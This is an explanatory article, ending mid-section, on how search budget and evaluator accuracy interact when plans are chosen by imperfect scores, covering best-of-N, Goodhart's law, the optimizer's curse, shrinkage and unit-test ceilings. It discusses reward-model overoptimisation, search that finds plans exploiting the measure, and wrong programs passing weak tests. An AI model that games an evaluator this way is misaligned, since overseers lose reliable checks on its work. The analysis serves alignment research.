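# Search budget and evaluator quality when choosing plans under imperfect evaluation

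## Searching for plans with an evaluator that makes mistakes

Many decisions involve listing options, estimating how good each one is, and carrying out the one with the best estimate. For example, a navigation program generates several routes across a city, predicts the travel time of each from a map and recent traffic, and recommends the one with the shortest predicted time.

A driver who follows the recommendation can still arrive late, for different reasons. The program may have evaluated only three routes, all of them slow. It may have found a fast route but misjudged it. Or it may have evaluated ten thousand routes, including one along a farm track that the map lists as a main road. The program then recommends that route because the map error makes it look faster than all the others. If the program had evaluated only three routes along well-known avenues, the error would have done no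 harm.

The same can happen when a language model writes a hundred solutions to a programming problem and a set of tests is used to pick one, or when a firm ranks fifty warehouse sites by a cost forecast. Extra searching helps only as far as the estimates separate good options from bad ones, and past some point it may make the choice worse.

### The parts and their names

Such a system has four parts. The *base distribution* consists of the routes the program tends to generate before any evaluation, each with its own probability. The *search* draws *candidate plans* from this distribution. An *evaluator* gives each candidate a *score*, which is an estimate of the plan's value and which many writers call a proxy. A *selection rule* then uses the scores to choose a plan, usually the one with the top score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that most optimisation is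 some variant of this rule, in which a function scores a space of options and the optimiser chooses something that scores highly.

The *true value* of a plan is how good it is by the standard the evaluator is meant to estimate. For a route, it is the time the drive really takes. Usually nobody can compute it in advance, which is why the evaluator exists. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) distinguishes the evaluator's score from true quality in AI systems that carry out research. It counts the evaluator as a component of the system because any reported gain depends on how closely the score tracks true quality. Akhbari splits the complaint that such systems lack "taste" into two faults that need different repairs. A system may fail to propose good candidates, or its evaluator may fail to score them faithfully.

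*MONA* (2025), a paper on training AI agents with an overseer who approves their steps, gives the standard reason for relying on an evaluator, which is that evaluating a plan is easier in practice than generating and executing one. This seems right, but an evaluator can be unreliable even when its task is easier.

The *search budget* is the number of candidates, N, that the system generates and scores, or the computation it uses to do so. The simplest way to use it is *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score.

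### Having a good plan and choosing it

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is good. If each candidate is good with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises quickly with N. With p = 0.27, ten candidates give 96% coverage.

Real problems differ in difficulty, so coverage rises more slowly with more samples. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, on the MATH set of mathematics problems. The model solves an average problem 27% of the time, but its coverage at ten tries is only 61% because it fails almost every attempt at 44 of the 128 problems. Coverage reaches 98% with many more samples.

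The user, however, receives one answer. Iyengar therefore writes success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected | it exists)

A common evaluator for mathematics is majority vote, which scores each answer by the number of samples that agree with it. On MATH, its accuracy levels off near 43%. On more than half of the problems, the model produced a correct answer among its samples but the vote selected a wrong one. Current models would give different numbers, but the gap comes from how well the evaluator selects among the samples, and more sampling only raises the chance that they include a correct answer.

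### Goodhart's law

When voting stops improving the results, extra samples are merely wasted. *Overoptimisation* is worse because selection is so strong that true value falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* using reward models, which are evaluators trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They treat it as an instance of Goodhart's law, an older and broader idea.

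Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Keith Hoskin later recast the remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the version most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that attempts to express the adage mathematically are recent.

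*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms the adage covers into four categories. All four can affect the navigation program.

- *Regressional*: choosing the best score also selects for luck in the scoring, so the route with the shortest predicted time is likely to be one whose prediction erred on the short side (the "optimizer's curse" of decision analysis).
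- *Causal*: acting on the score disturbs its link with the goal, as when the program sends every driver down the same quiet street and fills it.
- *Extremal*: strong selection reaches plans unlike the ordinary ones on which the score was a good guide, such as the farm track, and there the old relation between score and value no longer holds.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims exploits the measure, like residents who report false accidents to keep traffic off their road.

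Demski and Garrabrant suggest that these problems tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation grows stronger, so a designer who has dealt with the first should not assume the rest are gone. They offer the ordering as a rule of thumb, without measurements. They also argue that no outside adversary is needed, because a large enough space of plans will contain some that amount to adversarial strategies, and a powerful search can find them.

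More selection does not always do damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the evaluator makes very large mistakes. An evaluator that almost always makes small errors may therefore be safer to search against than one that is usually right but occasionally makes an enormous error.

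Researchers in several fields encountered the problem more or less separately. Decision analysts asked why the projects that look best in advance tend to disappoint, and Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Designers of game-playing programs faced a version of it too. A chess program looks ahead as many moves as time allows and then grades the resulting positions with a rough formula, so they had to ask how far a deeper search can make up for a poor formula. Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, worried about very capable systems maximising a slightly wrong objective, and some proposed selection rules that stop short of the maximum, such as quantilizers. The newest work concerns language models, where generating many answers and submitting one has become a standard way to improve accuracy.

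### Measuring how hard a search selects

N alone is an awkward measure of selection, because going from one candidate to a hundred changes the outcome a great deal, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 hardly changes it. Researchers therefore often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of selected plans has moved from the base distribution. To calculate it, they divide the probability that the selection procedure produces a given plan by the probability that a single unselected draw would produce it, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over all the plans the procedure picks. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a procedure that does no selecting has a KL divergence of zero.

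For best-of-N the calculation is short. Let u be the fraction of the base distribution that scores below the chosen plan. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below a given u with probability u^N, so the u of the best draw has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)), that is, log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/N, which gives

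KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

| Candidates (N) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the chosen plan outscores a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |

The right-hand column, N/(N + 1), describes a plan's *score*, and a plan can outscore nearly everything in the base distribution and still be worthless. The middle column grows only with the logarithm of N, so Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 nats with 60,000 candidates, the most they used.

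The formula is exact when no two candidates can tie, and otherwise it is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), after many papers had used the formula as an equality. Their simplest counterexample is a fair coin for which heads scores 1 and tails scores 0. As N grows, best-of-N picks heads almost every time, but heads already had a probability of one half, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when the search is unlikely to draw the same plan twice, which is a fair assumption for a long essay but not for a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

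KL divergence is also a poor measure of danger, because a small, well-aimed change to a system can alter its behaviour substantially while adding few nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards high scores, produces far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. It is still a serviceable scale within one method.

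### Where the next unit of effort should go

A designer with a little more computation or another week could use it to generate more candidates or to improve the evaluator with further tests, a second judge, or some hours of an expert's time. If the designer concludes that the search already selects too strongly, they could instead have it draw fewer candidates or draw them from somewhere else. When is each of these the better choice?

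No fixed rule for splitting the search budget seems to work best in every setting. Iyengar tested several rules of thumb, such as always using the strongest model or adding samples faster than checks, on mathematics, science questions and programming. Each rule scored at least 2.5 percentage points below the best available split in at least one setting.

Sometimes neither more search nor more evaluation helps. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines questions about videos, where one model proposes answers and another, the verifier, chooses among them. Where a simple vote already came close to the best result that any selection from the pool had achieved, adding the verifier did not help and sometimes did significant harm. Letting the proposing model zoom, crop and fetch more frames did not change the share of questions with a correct answer in the pool. In some other cases, the verifier did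 better when it ignored the candidates and answered the question itself. The paper supports using a verifier only where the vote leaves room for improvement and the verifier is clearly stronger than the proposing model and comes from a different model family.

Results like these count correct answers. Iyengar's formula scores abstaining the same as submitting a wrong answer, so under it a system never has a reason to abstain. Outside a benchmark there often is a reason, because carrying out a bad plan can do far more harm than missing a good one. As an invented example, suppose a good plan is worth 1 and a disastrous one is worth −200, and a wider search raises the chance of a good plan from 80% to 90% and the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%. The wider search finds good plans more often, but the expected value drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

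Asymmetric losses of this kind are the main argument for limiting a search even when more search would raise the success rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes limited optimisation as a complement to better oversight, because it might prevent failures that the overseer cannot detect. However, the paper says that choosing less aggressively is probably not worthwhile, since it holds back the system's planning on every task, including harmless ones. This is an expectation rather than a measurement, as the paper also says that hardly anyone has tried such methods in frontier systems. How far to trust it depends largely on the size of the 200.

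## Why the top-scoring plan is usually overrated

An evaluator can be right on average about every plan it scores and still overrate the plan that scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) show this in *The Optimizer's Curse* with three options whose true values are all zero. Suppose the options are projects and a consultant estimates the value of each. The estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that their errors average zero, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a firm that picks the top project expects, on average, to gain 0.85 but gains nothing. Smith and Winkler call this gap the expected disappointment. With ten projects, it grows to 1.54.

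This is the optimizer's curse: none of the individual estimates has a bias, but choosing the highest one selects for lucky errors.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that does not assume a normal distribution. The proof compares the chosen plan, which has the highest score, with the best plan, which has the highest true value. (They may be the same plan.) The chosen plan's score is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen plan's score exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best plan's score does. This excess averages zero for the best plan, because the scores are unbiased, so it must average zero or more for the chosen plan.

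The disappointment shrinks as the projects' true values get further apart. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the firm picks the best project 73% of the time. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, the average disappointment falls to 0.21 and the firm picks the best project 92% of the time. The 2006 paper gave disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 for these cases, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them after a reader pointed out a mistake in the simulation.

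The expected disappointment also depends on whether the estimates share their errors. For example, several plans for developing an oil field may rely on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. If the guess is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but the same plan may still come first. Positive correlation between the errors therefore reduces the expected disappointment, and negative correlation increases it.

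### How much search and accuracy are worth when errors are normal

A system that generates plans produces some good ones and some bad ones, so the next step is to let true values vary. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ:

score = true value + error

The variances add up, so the scores have variance 1 + σ². Write m for the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of N scores then averages m × √(1 + σ²). True value accounts for 1 of the 1 + σ² units of variance, and for normal variables this means that a plan with score s has an expected true value of s/(1 + σ²). Putting the two together gives

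expected true value of the chosen plan = m / √(1 + σ²)

expected disappointment = m × σ² / √(1 + σ²)

| N | m (true value with a perfect evaluator) | True value, σ = 1 | Disappointment, σ = 1 | True value, σ = 0.5 | Disappointment, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

With σ = 1, half of the top score is luck, however many plans are searched. Expected true value always rises with N because m does, so in this case more search never makes the choice worse on average. The gap between forecast and result also grows with N, and a designer who looks only at that gap might wrongly conclude that the search has gone too far.

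The table also shows that reducing the evaluator's error helps most when the error is large. With 100 candidates and σ = 2, the expected true value is 1.12. Halving the error raises it to 1.77, while searching ten times as many candidates raises it only to 1.45. At σ = 1, the two changes help almost equally, raising the expected value from 1.77 to 2.24 and 2.29 respectively. At σ = 0.5, halving the error gives 2.43, while the larger search gives 2.90. Improving accuracy may also take much more work, since halving the error by averaging independent judgements requires four judgements per plan.

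The assumption of independence can be relaxed a little. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* allows normal errors that are correlated with true value and finds that strong selection still raises true value without limit, provided that true values vary more than errors do. If errors vary more than true values and are negatively correlated with them strongly enough, selection lowers true value instead. The paper calls the ordinary case "benign" because the correlation between score and true value, measured only among the top plans, falls towards zero even as those plans get better. According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang, this correlation falls extremely slowly when the errors are normal and independent.

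### When very large errors are not rare enough

The reassuring result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution has a *light tail*, so an error of five standard deviations is very rare and one of ten practically never happens. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors occasionally happen. An example is a typing mistake that adds three zeros to a forecast.

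Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, studied what happens to true value when a search selects very hard on an imperfect evaluator's scores. If the evaluator's error is independent of true value and has a heavy enough tail, the expected true value of the selected plans first rises, then falls back to the average of the base distribution. They call this outcome catastrophic, meaning that the selection has achieved nothing.

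A plan with true value v scores above a threshold t if its error exceeds t − v. A better plan needs a smaller error to pass, and selection raises true value only through this advantage. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, a plan worth 0 needs an error above 10 to pass a threshold of 10, while a plan worth 1 needs an error above 9, which is about 15,000 times as likely. If errors instead have a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x³, the better plan is only 1.37 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, it is only 3% more likely to pass, so the plans that pass are nearly a random sample.

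Exponential errors fall in between, because one extra unit of true value multiplies a plan's chance of passing by the same factor at every high threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze the case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value rises and then levels off, at about 0.90 when errors average 0.1. Further selection then neither raises nor lowers it.

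Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the exact conditions for the return to the average:

- The error and the true value are independent, and the true value has a finite mean.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The chance that two independent errors add up to more than x must approach twice the chance that one of them alone exceeds x. In other words, when the sum is huge, a single huge error is almost always responsible.
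- The tail of the true value is lighter than that of the error by more than a linear factor. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(true value > t) / P(error > t) must go to zero as t grows.

They also prove a converse. If P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors, and true value has no upper limit, then strong enough selection can make the expected true value as high as desired. They further show that training with a KL penalty does not prevent the problem when the errors are heavy-tailed.

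An invented example shows the rise and fall in numbers. Half of all plans are good and worth 1, and the other half are bad and worth 0. The evaluator adds a positive error that exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³. (Subtracting a constant to make the errors average zero would change nothing about the selection.)

| Score a plan must exceed | Share of all plans that pass | Share of passing plans that are good |
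|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 89% |
| 2 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 0.12% | 58% |
| 99 | 0.0001% | 51% |

Keeping the top 56% of plans works well, but keeping only the top one in a million is barely better than tossing a coin. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, about one plan in 63,000 would pass a threshold of 5, and 99% of those would be good.

A high correlation between score and true value gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for power-law errors, the type in the example, whose tail is thicker than that of true value. If the correlation over all plans is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal case with σ = 1, the correlation is only 0.71, yet picking the best of a thousand plans did no harm.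 Measuring the correlation on ordinary plans therefore doesn't tell a designer which of these situations applies.

### Whether real evaluators have such errors

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, produced heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and, with the larger model, 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The rewards for the passages looked approximately normal. The larger model's rewards for random strings were harder to classify but still compatible with a light tail. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran an adversarial search for strings with unusually high rewards. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output, which is no sign of a heavy tail.

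This is decent evidence about these two models, which are several years old, and weaker evidence about evaluators in general. The measurements are of the reward, not its error, though a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual. Any search can also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, so an evaluator that forecasts profits, for example, may well make heavy-tailed errors.

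A more serious objection concerns the assumption that error and true value are independent. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called this assumption implausible because a proxy can stop working outside ordinary circumstances. In the reviewer's example, an expert can usually judge a research proposal, but a proposal full of superhumanly clever manipulation would break the link between rating and quality, and the resulting error would not resemble random noise. Thomas and Kwa had conceded much of this in the post, where they expect ambitious plans both to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. Kwa and colleagues write that independence seems to be violated in practice.

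The objection matters because independence rules out the worst outcomes. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the post, shows that selection with independent errors can never do worse than a random draw. For any fixed error, requiring the score to pass a threshold amounts to requiring the true value to pass a threshold, which cannot lower its average. This guarantee disappears when errors depend on true value. The same appendix constructs an evaluator that is unbiased at every level of true value but makes its largest errors on terrible plans, and strong selection then drives true value down without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach the same result even when the error's variance is the same at every level and only the thickness of its tail differs.

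*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes a counterintuitive case in which true values are never negative and the worst plans tend to have the largest errors. Selection then drives true value to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. So checking that the error has a light tail is not enough to rule out this failure.

The objection is probably correct for reward models. Independent normal errors cannot produce the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. If reward models' errors are light-tailed, the more likely cause is that the errors depend on what the plan contains.

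### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat the scores as the noisy measurements they are. Before seeing a plan's score, the decision maker has some idea of how good plans of this kind tend to be, which statisticians call a *prior*. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the score into a revised estimate, the *posterior mean*. If the prior is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and the error on this plan is normal with variance σ², then

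revised estimate = μ + (score − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The formula is called *shrinkage* because it pulls the score towards the prior mean, and it pulls harder when the score is noisier. In the table for normal errors, with σ = 1 and a hundred candidates, the top score averages 3.55. The formula halves this to 1.77, which is the expected true value of the top-scoring plan. Smith and Winkler prove more generally that someone who chooses by posterior means, with the right prior, is not disappointed on average.

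If every plan has the same prior and the same σ, the formula shrinks all scores by the same proportion, so the ranking and the choice of plan don't change. Only the forecast improves, which still helps someone who must decide whether the top plan is worth carrying out.

The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, plan A scores 3 with noise σ = 2, and plan B scores 1.5 with noise σ = 0.5. The revised estimates are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so B is the better choice even though its score is half of A's.

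The effect is considerable in a large search. Suppose the pool contains 50 plans scored with σ = 0.5 and 50 scored with σ = 2. The second group's scores are more spread out, so the highest raw score nearly always belongs to one of its plans, and the expected true value of that choice is about 1.0. Choosing by revised estimates yields about 2.0, as would choosing by raw score from the first group alone. Adding the second group therefore halves the expected true value of choosing by raw score, even though every error is normal and independent of true value. The rule that more search never hurts holds only if errors are equally large for all plans or the selection rule accounts for the difference.

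With a fixed prior, the correction does not depend on how many plans the search considered, which statisticians have found odd enough to call a paradox. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checks this by simulating drug compounds measured with σ² = 4, for which the formula keeps one fifth of the measured value. In 500 trials he picked one of ten compounds at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measurement. The slope relating true to measured value was 0.19 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, so a given measurement needed about the same correction in both.

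Senn then shows how fragile this is. Compounds often come from one chemical family, which may be better or worse than usual as a whole. In his example, one compound measures 3, the others average 1, and σ² is one half. If the compounds are independent, the revised estimate for the first is 2. If a hundred compounds share a family and all the variation is between families, his formula gives about 1.0. If most of the variation is within the family, it can give about 2.2. A researcher who has tested only one family cannot tell from the data which case applies and has to assume the answer in the prior.

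### Does a good Bayesian need to limit the search?

Essays such as *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* presented Bayesian estimation as the cure for overrating the top-scoring plan. It is a further step to conclude that a decision maker who estimates correctly can search as widely as computation allows.

If the prior and the model of the errors are correct, widening the search cannot lower the expected true value of the plan with the highest revised estimate. Adding a candidate cannot lower the highest revised estimate, and revised estimates are right on average. This holds for heavy tails as well. In the example with good and bad plans, someone who knows how the errors behave can work out that a plan scoring just above 1 has a 94% chance of being good, compared with 60% for a score of 9 and 51% for a score of 99. They would therefore pass over the highest scores and choose a plan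 scoring just above 1, which a wider search makes easier to find.

Someone who wrongly believed the errors were normal would apply the same rule and treat the score of 99 as almost certain proof that the plan is good. Smaller mistakes about the errors also lead to worse choices. In the pool of 50 accurately scored and 50 inaccurately scored plans, a designer who assumes that σ is 1 for the noisier scores when it is really 2 gets an expected true value of about 1.4, compared with 2.0 under correct shrinkage.

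Ben-Haim raises a practical difficulty with the probability distributions that the method requires, asking "where do you get these pdf's?" He prefers a rule that doesn't use a prior. Given a minimum acceptable value, the rule picks the plan whose score could be wrong by the largest multiple of its own typical error without the plan falling below that minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, it picks plan B from the earlier example, and with a minimum of 1.2, it picks plan A. The rule therefore requires choosing a minimum instead of a prior, and it still requires knowing how noisy each score is.

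Statisticians partly solve this by estimating the prior from the scores themselves, using what are called hierarchical models. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both that paper and Smith and Winkler's use such models. More recent versions try to be less rigid. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), for example, gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor. These methods work well for ordinary plans, which supply plenty of data, but much less well for the extreme ones, where a wide search finds its top scorers.

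In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. The usual argument for that claim assumes that the prior is objectively correct, or at least that one of its hypotheses is true. Without that assumption, a Bayesian can see estimate after estimate turn out too high and still not fully correct for it. Demski would rather require *calibration*, meaning that past results leave no systematic way to adjust the estimates up or down. He thinks this largely deals with luck in the scoring, but it does not deal with extreme plans, because there are too few past results to calibrate on.

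*AISC team report*, from a research group at AI Safety Camp, comes to a similar view. Maximising expected value would be the best policy with ideal beliefs. In practice, the plans that look best usually lie outside the region where designers have data, so the choice depends heavily on prior assumptions about how reliable the score is there.

Demski also considers a system that is uncertain about the goal itself, and so spreads its belief over many candidate goals and maximises the average. He sees no reason why a mixture of slightly wrong goals should withstand strong optimisation when each of them alone would not. In the worst case, the true goal needs more than half of the total weight to guarantee that the chosen plan takes it into account at all, since otherwise a plan can sacrifice it to satisfy all the others.

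Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that this worst case assumes a goal whose value grows roughly in proportion to the resources devoted to it. He argued that if people lose a great deal whenever a key ingredient of what they value is missing, and the system's beliefs include this fact, a plan that eliminates the ingredient will score badly on average, so the damage will probably be limited. He agreed that the truth must be among the hypotheses, and hoped to ensure this by making the set of candidate goals very large. Demski accepted that such information about what people value helps, but not that it clearly solves the problem. His intuition is that greater certainty about the goal justifies stronger selection, but only perfect certainty could justify unlimited selection.

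The theorem about correct priors does not conflict with that intuition, since it does not show how to obtain a correct prior. For a modest search among familiar plans, an approximate prior is probably good enough, and shrinkage is easy to apply. But a search over millions of candidates relies on the part of the prior that nobody has been able to check.

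## Evaluators that accept or reject: how errors cap the value of search

Many evaluators accept or reject a plan instead of scoring it. A program passes or fails its unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A building inspector approves a design or sends it back. The obvious way to search with such an evaluator is to generate candidate plans one at a time, carry out the first one it accepts, and give up after N attempts if it accepts none. Shrinkage can't improve the choice here, because all accepted plans get the same verdict.

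The evaluator can reject a good plan or accept a bad one, so three numbers describe the search:

- p is the share of good plans in the base distribution.
- τ is the *true positive rate*, the share of good plans that the evaluator accepts.
- f is the *false positive rate*, the share of bad plans that it accepts.

A single attempt yields a plan that is both good and accepted with probability a = τp. It yields an accepted plan of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The evaluator accepts at least one of N plans with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever attempt produces the first accepted plan, that plan is good with probability a/s, because every attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Multiplying the two gives

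P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds for a system that generates all N candidates and then picks at random among the accepted ones. Stopping at the first acceptance therefore saves computation without lowering the chance of success.

### The ceiling

N appears only in the second factor, which approaches 1 as the search gets longer. The first factor, a/s, is the evaluator's *precision*, the share of accepted plans that are good, and the probability of success can never exceed it. Further search makes the evaluator more likely to accept some plan, but it doesn't make an accepted plan more likely to be good.

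The table shows the chance of success for three invented cases, all with τ = 0.9.

| Attempts (N) | p = 0.3, f = 0.1 | p = 0.01, f = 0.1 | p = 0.01, f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 78% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 79% | 8.3% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 8.3% | 90% |

In the first case a = 0.27 and s = 0.34, so the ceiling is 0.79, and ten attempts nearly reach it. The second case uses the same evaluator on a harder task, where only one plan in a hundred is good. The evaluator accepts eleven bad plans for every good one, and the ceiling drops to 0.08. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001 raises the ceiling to 0.90.

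The pattern is easier to see in the odds that an accepted plan is good:

good : bad among accepted plans = p/(1 − p) × τ/f

When good plans are rare, p/(1 − p) is tiny, so a high ceiling requires a large τ/f. Since τ cannot exceed 1, nearly all of the improvement has to come from lowering f. In the second case, an evaluator that accepted every good plan would raise the ceiling only from 8.3% to 9.2%. A ceiling of 90% requires a false positive rate of about 0.04 when p = 0.3, about 0.001 when p = 0.01, and about 0.0001 when p = 0.001.

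Rejecting good plans does less harm, because a longer search can usually find another one. It matters more when attempts are few. On a benchmark of real software faults, Iyengar found that an AI agent fixed 32.5% of them when the system submitted its only attempt unchecked. When a language-model judge had to approve the attempt first, the figure fell to 25.1%. (This count gives the judge no credit for the bad repairs it stopped.)

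A small trial can fail to reveal a low ceiling on the success rate. After ten attempts, the second and third cases in the table are only 3 percentage points apart, although one will level off at 8% and the other at 90%. Iyengar shows that false positives lower the chance of success by at most N × f, so with f = 0.001 and ten attempts the loss is at most 1 percentage point. A long search is also more worthwhile with the better evaluator. The system gets within 5% of its ceiling after 27 attempts with f = 0.1, and after 299 with f = 0.001.

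Because p, τ and f differ from task to task, the formula applies to each task separately, and the overall ceiling is the average of the separate ceilings. This average can be far from the ceiling calculated from the average false positive rate. Suppose that p = 0.01 on every task, but f is 0 on half of the tasks and 0.2 on the others. The average false positive rate is 0.1, as in the second case, yet the ceiling is 52% instead of 8%. Real tests can be about this uneven. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that the published tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few.

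The formula also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. A language model often produces near-copies of the same answer, and Iyengar warns that this may bias the predictions, especially when N is large.

### Resampling against unit tests

For language models, the finding goes back to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The paper responded to the hope that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by trying again until its answer passed a check. This can work when the check is a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong proof. With f = 0 the ceiling is 1, and any model that sometimes succeeds will eventually find a correct answer. Unit tests accept some wrong programs, so Stroebl and colleagues measured how much this matters.

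They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and other researchers later added many more. The original tests served as the evaluator and the extended ones as the standard of correctness. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

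One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded each number down to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended ones. Other programs mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Some of these failures are debatable, since the tasks do not always specify how to handle unusual cases.

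The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe this as weaker models producing more false positives, but they plot one minus the precision, not f. The distinction matters because Iyengar, using the same programs, found that the tests accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak model's. Weak models still have lower precision because they write so few correct programs.

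With unlimited attempts, a weak model's accuracy rises to its precision, the share of its accepted answers that are correct, and no higher. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than that, the weak model can never catch up. This was true of many of the weaker models compared with GPT-4o. The limit depends on the tests as well as the model, so better tests would raise it. The problem came mostly from tasks with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks.

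The wrong programs that passed were also less likely to follow instructions about naming variables, adding comments or keeping lines short. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that the ceiling affects training too, since developers often build training data by keeping only the answers that pass a check. The share of wrong examples in that data would be one minus the check's precision, however many answers the developers generated.

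### Why the best number of attempts can be small

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. Now suppose that carrying out a good plan is worth 1 and carrying out a bad one is worth −c. With a single value of p, precision is the same on every attempt, so an accepted plan has the same average value whichever attempt it came from. If that average is positive, the system should search for as long as it can, and if it is negative, the system should not start. So under the single-task formula, there is no reason to stop after, say, three attempts.

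Stroebl and colleagues found that stopping early was nevertheless best. Using the 200 programs per HumanEval task, they simulated a system that submits the first passing program among up to K attempts. A correct program scored 1, a wrong one scored between 0 and −8, and finding none that passed scored 0. They averaged the scores over 1,000 random orderings of the programs. When a wrong program scored −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though extra attempts carried no penalty.

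The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so a system that is still searching is probably working on a hard one, where most passing programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model whose parameters they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the language model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These parameters give the following results:

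| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Share of passing programs that are correct | Highest cost at which the attempt is worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 42% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% | 0.62 |

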